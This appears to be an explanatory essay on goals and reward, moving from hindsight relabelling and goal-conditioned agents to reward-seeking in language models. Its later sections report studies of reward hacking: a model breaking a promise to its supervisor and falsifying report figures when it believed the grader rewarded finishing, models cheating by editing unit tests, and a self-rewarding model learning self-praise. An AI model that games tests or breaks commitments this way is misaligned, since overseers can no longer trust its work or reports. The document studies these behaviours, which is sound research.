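The second copy contains a reward, so values can spread back from it as they did from the monkey's apple. For the goal 0011, the string 0010 gets a value of 0.9, then 0110 gets 0.81, and so on. None of this directly concerns 1101, but over many episodes the network is trained on many strings paired with many goals, and in every case flipping a bit that differs from the goal brings the reward closer. A network that learns this pattern can reach goals it has never reached before. The learner solved the puzzle for strings of up to 50 bits with hindsight replay, compared with 13 bits without it.

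The agent learns from the reward for reaching 0011, although the reward did not motivate it, since it was never trying to get there. The dopamine stimulation that made mice prefer a flavour was similar in one respect, because the mice would not work for the stimulation itself.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. The learner failed at all three tasks without hindsight replay and solved them almost perfectly with it. The researchers then tried rewarding the arm for getting the object closer to its target. Some versions rewarded the change in distance, much like potential-based shaping. With these rewards, the learner solved none of the tasks, with or without hindsight replay. Some learners stopped touching the box, apparently because early clumsy pushes tended to move it in the wrong direction and reduced their reward.

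### Goal-reaching methods in 2025 and 2026

Hindsight replay is still widely used. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call it the "ubiquitous method" for changing goals after the fact when an agent can only succeed or fail. Their own method updates the agent's values for every possible goal after every move. They tested it in a survival game with 512 goals, from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. Their network takes only the state as input and outputs values for all 512 goals at once, so training was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. Storing a separate copy of each episode for every goal would have been 264 times slower than their method.

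The network did well on hard goals but worse than simpler methods on some easy ones. Matthews and colleagues think this is because it has to divide its capacity among all 512 goals, though only one matters at a time. They got the best results by using it to train a second network that receives the current goal as an input.

Other methods need no hand-written reward. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used contrastive learning in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. In this method, a network is given a state, an action and several possible later states, one from later in the same run and the others from different runs. By learning to pick out the one from the same run, the network learns which actions tend to lead to which states. The agent then takes the action most likely to lead to its goal. Most such networks have two to five layers, but much deeper ones performed between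 2 and 50 times better and produced new kinds of behaviour. With 4 layers, a simulated human body fell over or threw itself towards the target. With 16 it walked there, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in its way.

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) reports that an agent using the contrastive method learned useful skills when it practised with only one difficult goal, long before it first reached that goal. The researchers say they have no theory of why this works. The result is surprising partly because Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that agents learn faster by practising with many goals, even when the engineer cares about only one.

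In the room example, value depends only on distance. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that build this dependence into the network, using a kind of distance that can differ between the way there and the way back, as on a steep hill. A goal can also cover more than one state, since many arrangements of a kitchen count as having washed the dishes. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) applies hindsight to sets of states for this reason.

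Many robots now take their goals in words, which makes hindsight relabelling harder. A bit string shows exactly which goal the agent reached, but deciding which instruction a robot has carried out takes judgment. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a model that can interpret video to make this decision. If a robot that should have put a green container in a bowl puts the tape in instead, the model relabels the attempt "put the tape in the bowl". It can also mark an attempt as having achieved nothing worth naming. The standard training method compares several attempts at the same instruction, so the robot learns nothing when all of them fail. On a real robot arm, relabelling raised success from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the standard method.

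Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, did the same with language models that use websites and software tools. A model that checks seven suppliers and finds only one offer, slightly above the price limit, has failed at its task, but it has correctly completed a comparison that someone else might have asked for. Adding relabelled failures to the training examples raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone. Ding used models that are now well behind the best ones, so the gain for current models may differ.

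### An agent that picks its own goals

In all these systems, a person or a training program supplies the goal. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose goals for itself. He splits the agent's problem into two levels. At the lower level, the agent pursues a goal g and receives the 1-or-0 reward. At the upper level, it chooses g using a measure, called a subjective function, that depends on the agent's own state.

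The agent can't simply choose the goal with the highest value. In the room example, an agent in room B would set itself the goal of being in room B, which it has already achieved. Gershman's alternative is to choose the goal that promises the most pleasant surprise. The value of a goal is the discounted reward the agent can really expect, and V̂ is the agent's own estimate of that value:

V(s) = expected total of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

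δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

U(s) = expected total of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

Here γ is the discount (0.9 in the room example), and all the quantities depend on g. The second line is the familiar reward prediction error. The third adds up future errors as the first adds up future rewards, and Gershman calls the result expected prediction error. If V̂ stays fixed while the agent adds up the errors, every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, as the intermediate terms do in shaping, which leaves

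U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

So a goal is attractive to the extent that the agent will do better at it than expected. Gershman also allows a mixture of value and surprise, αV + (1 − α)U, which equals V − (1 − α)V̂. The table uses invented values and sets α to 0.2.

| Goal | V | V̂ | Surprise, U | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within reach, but underestimated | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
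| Overestimated | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.26 |

The agent picks the third goal. Once it has learned that goal's true value, V̂ rises to 0.6, the surprise falls to 0 and the mixture falls to 0.12. The agent then goes back to the goal it had mastered, unless it can find something new to learn.

Gershman's agent would pass Craig's test, unlike ordinary goal-conditioned agents. An ordinary agent stops at its goal because the engineer ends the episode. If the episode continued, the agent would stay there collecting reward. Gershman's agent stops pursuing a goal on its own, but it does so because it has learned to predict success, so a single lucky success might not be enough to make it stop.

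An agent that can choose its own reward could also cheat by assigning a high reward to every state. Ainslie's solitaire player, who could claim a win at any time, has the same problem. Gershman answers that such an agent would come to expect high reward everywhere, so it would never get more than it expected and would gain nothing by cheating.

Gershman reports no simulation or experiment. He judges the idea by whether it would lead an agent to cover many goals, move on quickly, reuse calculations it already makes and resist self-deception. He also considers how well it fits earlier findings about people. In one gambling experiment, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. People also tend to prefer tasks at which they are improving, and payments that rise over time, even when the total is smaller.

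The theory fits some of the evidence too easily. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic tests, and Gershman suggests this is because they are too optimistic and so expect bad surprises. Pigeons will accept half as much food in return for lights that signal early whether food is coming, and he suggests this is because they are too pessimistic. Unless researchers measure these expectations separately, the theory can account for either behaviour.

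I think a harder problem is how the agent could know which goals it underestimates.

If the agent had access to a goal's true value of 0.6, it would already have corrected its estimate of 0.2. It would need a second estimate that it learns separately, perhaps from how often its estimates for similar goals have been wrong. Gershman leaves it to future simulations to show when the method works and whether it can handle a very large number of goals. He also proposes experiments to test whether the method predicts which goals people choose and whether dopamine helps cause the choice.

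Gershman acknowledges that the agent may persist with bad goals. Splitting the problem in two makes pursuit easier because the agent can ignore everything except how to reach g, but it may then fail to notice that g was a poor choice. People have the same weakness, and Gershman suggests drug addiction as a possible example. Some people who misuse prescription drugs plan skilfully, moving from doctor to doctor until one writes a prescription, so their ability to pursue goals seems intact and the fault lies in the goal. Persistence can still be useful when many goals compete for attention, when thinking takes a lot of time or effort, or when rewards are rare.

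### Games that people invent

People often choose goals that nobody needs them to reach. In an experiment that Gershman describes, Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall. Most took one within easy reach. When the researchers suggested playing a game to get the pencil, the children tended to choose one they had to jump for. Adults do similar things. For example, one man holds a record for visiting 46,495 pubs.

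In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected 98 goals by showing people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asking them to invent a one-player game that produces a score. They then translated each game by hand into a short computer program that takes a record of what the player did and returns the score, so it works as a reward function.

These goals require more than reaching a given state (s = g). In one game, the player has to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A player who walks over and puts the block down leaves the room in much the same state but has not played the game. The program distinguishes the two because it checks the order of events as well as the result.

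The games had a lot in common. Of the 126 distinct structures in the programs, the five most frequent made up almost half of all occurrences, though 63 appeared only once. People also relied on a sense of what can be done with each object. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues used the programs to build a model that invents games. The model learned to score programs by comparing the human games with scrambled versions of them. It then repeatedly altered programs and kept the highest-scoring ones of each type. One hundred people rated games without knowing whether a person or the model had made them. They rated the model's games about as highly as human ones when people had also produced games of that type. The model's games of new types seemed less human and harder to understand. Some combined parts that made sense separately but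 not together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

The study shows that a program can describe what counts as success in a game. It doesn't show that people find the score rewarding, since nobody measured how hard they would work for it. The participants also invented their games at an experimenter's request.

### What a new goal costs a machine and a person

Changing one input gives a trained agent a new target. The agent has no hunger or fatigue to compete with that target unless an engineer adds them to the reward function, and it gets the same reward for reaching a meaningless string as for reaching a useful one. In people, a new goal takes up working memory, as the experiments with fractals showed, and has to compete with older drives, as a hunger striker's goal competes with hunger.

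The machine's advantage is smaller during training. An agent may need millions of moves to learn how to reach its goals, whereas people can start working towards a fractal after reading one label. Goals can also interfere with each other inside a network. Matthews and colleagues' agent did worse on easy goals because it was learning about so many others. Extra goals also made learning harder for Molinaro and Collins's students, but the students were limited by memory during the task, whereas the agent was probably limited by the capacity of its network.

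An engineer or a training program normally sets an artificial agent's goal, just as an experimenter sets the goal for a person looking at fractals. A child who jumps for a pencil sets part of the goal herself. Gershman's agent would set its entire goal, but it would do so by a rule that an engineer had written.

When the agent's goal input changes from 1101 to 0011, reaching 1101 immediately stops earning reward, though the agent still knows how to reach it. People seem to drop old goals less completely, since old labels on fractals still affected learning after new ones had replaced them. Nobody has tested whether people still want a goal image once the task is over. An agent may also keep pursuing the old target, whatever the new instruction is, if it trained with only one goal and no relabelled episodes, because that training didn't teach it that the goal input matters.

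## Language models trained on a reward signal

The agents that solved the bit-string puzzle received their goal as an input. Language models receive instructions as text, but that text usually doesn't include the reward used to train them. A language model is a neural network that writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each possible next piece is. The model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of writing. Engineers then give it tasks, score its attempts and use the scores to adjust the weights further.

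The grader is whatever produces the score. It may be a program that tests code the model has written. For answers that no program can check, engineers often use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people will prefer.

### From a score to a change in the weights

In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares each score with the group's average. If we leave out some refinements, each attempt then changes the weights as follows:

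change in weights = η × (score − average score) × ∇ log p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the text of that attempt, ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make that text more likely, and η (eta) is a small step size. The table shows the middle term for 16 attempts, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Right answers out of 16 | Average score | Middle term for a right answer | Middle term for a wrong answer |
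|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None to score | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | None to score |

The middle term works like a reward prediction error, with the group's average as the prediction. A rare success changes the weights greatly, and the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails.

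The training software calculates the score after the model has finished writing, and the model never receives it as input. The model could complete its training without ever representing a score, and the scores would still shape it. So reward can cause learning without being one of the learner's goals.

Training on a reward signal changes a model's weights, and engineers can sometimes isolate the changes that come from a particular way of earning a high score. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. When a monitor caught the model cheating, they confined the resulting update to a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. Deleting these weights could prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model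 still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

A reward model can also treat means as ends before the language model is trained on it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only because they think it leads to something else they want. For example, if raters prefer answers with citations because such answers tend to be accurate, a reward model trained on their ratings may reward the citations themselves. The language model could then earn that reward even when its answer is inaccurate, just as a learner in the chocolate example could earn reward for the fridge door with no chocolate inside.

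### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an agent as trying to maximise its reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the idea that we can think of every goal as maximising a reward signal as one of the field's dogmas. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, had already disputed a related assumption, that a trained agent will want reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, and argues that training will not usually produce one.

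In Turner's example, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see friends". Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward. Most people don't order pizza while thinking about how strongly it will activate their reward circuits, but someone who did would become more inclined to pursue reward.

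Turner then imagines someone who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the agent was doing, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The agent may later work out what the button does, but it has no reason to press it, since a wish for button presses never produced any of the behaviour that training strengthened. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train the agent to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away, which is what it now cares about. Turner thinks people mostly avoid stimulating their own reward systems directly for the same reason.

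Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even if it keeps whatever earns the most reward. He points out that evolution selected animals for reproductive success without making them want it above all else. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, an agent that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward.

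Turner states several of the argument's limits. It applies only to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, as the formula above does. An agent that plans by searching for the action with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, because its designers built it to. Turner also concedes that some people care about reward for its own sake, and suspects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza and feel no pleasure.

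Turner's argument seems weaker when the learner starts out as a language model, a case he had not yet considered. He asks why an untrained agent would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. But a language model has learned from text about graders, test scores and the training of language models before anyone scores its first attempt, so thoughts about reward are already available for training to strengthen.

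### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles to collect a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent became good at the game, but when they put the coin elsewhere, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of the right behaviour for the wrong reason.

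Three agents with different aims would have behaved identically throughout that training. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical further rule change that the agent knows about.

| What the agent pursues | Coin at the end of the level | Coin in the middle | Reward now comes from avoiding the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Runs to the end and takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
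| The end of the level | Runs to the end and takes the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| The reward | Runs to the end and takes the coin | Takes the coin, if it knows that coins earn reward | Avoids the coin |

Langosco's agent resembles the rats that kept working for a light after the sugar had made them sick. In both cases, something that had accompanied the reward kept guiding behaviour without it. But the rats had wanted the sugar first, and the light gained its value from it. The agent may never have learned to pursue the coin, since reaching the coin had always meant reaching the end of the level.

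The devaluation test is also less informative here than it was for the rats. The experimenters knew the rats had learned that the sugar was bad, because the rats had refused it. Langosco's agent had stopped learning by the time the coin moved, so it could not have discovered that reaching the end of the level no longer brought a reward. If training had continued, the agent would have received no reward for running past the coin, and the behavior would probably have faded, as a rat's interest in a light does when no food follows it.

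### Varied training and general strategies

The end of the level worked as a substitute for reward because every training level had the same layout. A language model trains on mathematics, programming, conversation and much else, and no single object accompanies reward in all of them. A model can earn reward in almost all of them, however, by working out what the grader scores highly and producing it. Those who reply to Turner therefore argue that varied training can favour models that aim at reward itself.

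An invented example shows why variety in the training tasks matters. Suppose that each task has its own trick, that thinking about the grader works in every task, and that the model is at first 100,000 times as likely to use the trick as to think about the grader. Each round of training on a task multiplies the tendency to use either strategy by 1.1. Over 200 rounds, the tendency to think about the grader grows in every round, while the tendency to use a particular trick grows only in rounds on its own task.

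| Number of tasks | Rounds that strengthen each trick | Rounds that strengthen thinking about the grader | Final ratio of grader-thinking to trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 16 to 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 280 to 1 |

The amount of training is the same in every row. The example assumes that what the model learns about scoring well with one grader carries over completely to the others, and that a rare habit grows by the same proportion as a common one. Both assumptions may fail in real training.

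The essay *Physics of RL* analyzes a toy model of this competition. In the model, the rarer reward-focused reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general theory of which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, describes those pressures as measurable quantities, whereas most earlier discussion relied on verbal argument. Researchers could use such measurements to test, for example, the argument that varied training favours reward-seeking.

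Turner wrote that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, while any one skill gets practice only on its own task. But he added that the same training selects equally for agents that just do the things it rewards. Doing what the user asks also works across tasks, so variety alone can't explain why a model would come to serve the grader instead of the user. Training favors one over the other only on tasks where the two conflict, as when a faulty test accepts code that does not work. A model that serves the grader scores higher on those tasks, so the pressure to serve the grader grows with their number.

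### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

To find out whether a real model aims at its reward, researchers have to test it where what the grader rewards differs from what everyone else wants, as in the last column of the CoinRun table. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests on OpenAI's o3. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

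To teach the model what the grader wants, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the model could not just copy the behaviour. Simply telling the model the preferences does not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

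A single belief would still have been ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code might conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users. In a trial run, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So the researchers set the grader against a rival. One copy of o3 learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks in code and users wanted single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. For any such feature, they calculated

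grader gap = rate(when the grader wants it and users don't) − rate(when users want it and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either preference has a gap of about 0, and one that follows the users' preference has a negative gap. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, so that changes could still show in features that were already very common or very rare.

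The experiment used three features of coding style that hardly anyone has a reason to care about. The documents described four authorities, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Combining the six possible pairs of authorities with the three features and two directions gave 36 copies of each version of o3. OpenAI had saved the four versions at successive points in a single training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

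Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early model versions to the late ones, whichever other authority it was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later models had just become better at learning from documents, which should have affected every pair. The increase was clear on some tests but doubtful on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

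Another experiment created a conflict between honesty and completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete the task. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
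|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late version recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and broke it. The two versions differed similarly in a second task, where the model had to falsify figures in a report to succeed.

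The late version broke the promise much less often when it learned from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty. If it learned instead that the grader rewarded finishing, it broke the promise about as often as it had without the documents. So the late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would be rewarded.

The method passed most of the researchers' checks. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority, and the method usually identified the right one. It was least reliable for the copy trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing unit tests when Redwood Research, a safety organisation, rewarded them for passing. On one style feature, the average grader gap was 86 points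 in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

Evidence for the rise during training comes from one run of one family of models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after training on checkable tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a failure on a new model may only reflect a poor setup. vigji's result could also be correct, if Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to favour reward-seeking.

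### Grader approval as an end or a means

On the test of new actions, the late version of o3 was more like the salt-starved rats than the rats with the light. It adopted a coding style because of a belief about the grader, without first receiving any reward for that style. Similarly, the salt-starved rats approached a lever as soon as salt became valuable, whereas the rats with the light had to press the lever before they could learn that it produced the light.

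But the experiment does not show that the model values approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both a model that does and one that wants approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights. A more modest explanation is that training may have taught the model that doing a task means passing its tests, so it treats the grader's preferences only as information about what counts as doing well. This explanation also applies to the people who learned from fractals.

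A devaluation test could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could write documents in which graders still score every attempt but nobody uses the scores to train or select models any more. A model that sought approval only to avoid being changed should then stop favouring the grader. A model that valued approval in itself should carry on, and so should one that treats passing the tests as the definition of the task. To separate the last two, the documents could also say that the developers no longer accept the tests as a measure of success, though a grader still runs them.

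### Signals inside the model

Researchers can read and change the activity of every unit in a language model, but this is not an exact counterpart to brain scans and recordings, because the model has no older motivational system for a new goal to engage. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Another model, Claude Fable 5, represented environments differently depending on whether they were easy or hard to cheat in, and the difference grew during training.

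Anthropic's researchers also steered Fable 5, which means they added or subtracted a pattern of activity while the model ran. Steering against the pattern that represented the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned. This is evidence that the representation helps to produce the behaviour, whereas most of the human scanning studies show only correlations. It is not evidence that the pattern represents how good an outcome is. A student who forgot what the examiner was looking for would also get a lower mark, whether or not the student cared about marks.

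Neuroscientists look for signals in the brain that behave like values or prediction errors. In 2024, Can Demircan and colleagues found such signals in Llama 3 70B as it played simple games described in its prompt. Some features closely matched the errors of temporal-difference learning, and interfering with these features disrupted the model's estimates of value. Llama had learned only to predict text, so the signals did not require training on rewards.

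The rewards in those games were points described in the prompt, unrelated to the scores that engineers use to change a model's weights. Llama could track the points without caring about them, as someone who doesn't care about football can follow a match. If a network can compute a prediction error for a reward that doesn't motivate it, then finding such a signal in a model is not enough to show that the model wants anything, even if the signal affects the model's output. The striatum's response to goal images left the same doubt.

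### Compared with reward in a brain

An animal computes its reward inside its own body, using rules that, according to Byrnes, come largely from its genes. A language model's reward comes from separate software, which engineers can rewrite without changing the model. Some training methods include a network that predicts this reward, much as the brain's learned values do, but engineers usually discard the network when training ends.

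Dopamine also supports both learning and motivation in animals, whereas the score supports only learning. Rats that lose dopamine stop looking for food, even food they already know about. When training ends and the scores stop, a language model's weights stay as they are, and it keeps behaving as it was trained to. Information about graders, from its training or from the text in front of it, can affect its behaviour from moment to moment, even when no grader is present.

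Food and water are worth more to an animal when it is hungry or thirsty, but a right answer scores 1 however many times the model has given it. The model does learn less from a task as it masters it, but that is because each new score is compared with an average that has risen close to it, not because the model has had enough. Craig's test is also uninformative here, because it can't distinguish a satisfied model from one that has run out of turns. A model stops writing when it has produced a complete answer, because training taught it where answers end, and the software then gives it the next task.

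Whether a language model can redefine its reward depends on how engineers set up its training. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored itself. After each answer, the software asked it what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted to give, with no criteria, and used that number to adjust its weights. In half of the 60 runs, the scoring instructions described this as a chance for the model to shape itself, while in the other half they only asked for a grade. All the runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models were very different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense.

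One model learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Gershman's argument that an agent gains nothing by setting all its rewards high applies only partly here. If the model gives 9 to all 16 answers to a question, each one scores 9 − 9 = 0 relative to the average, and nothing changes. But if answers containing self-praise get a 9 and the others get a 6, training makes self-praise more common. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test which features of the setup mattered. Zhong, not the model, also decided before training began that the model's own ratings would count.
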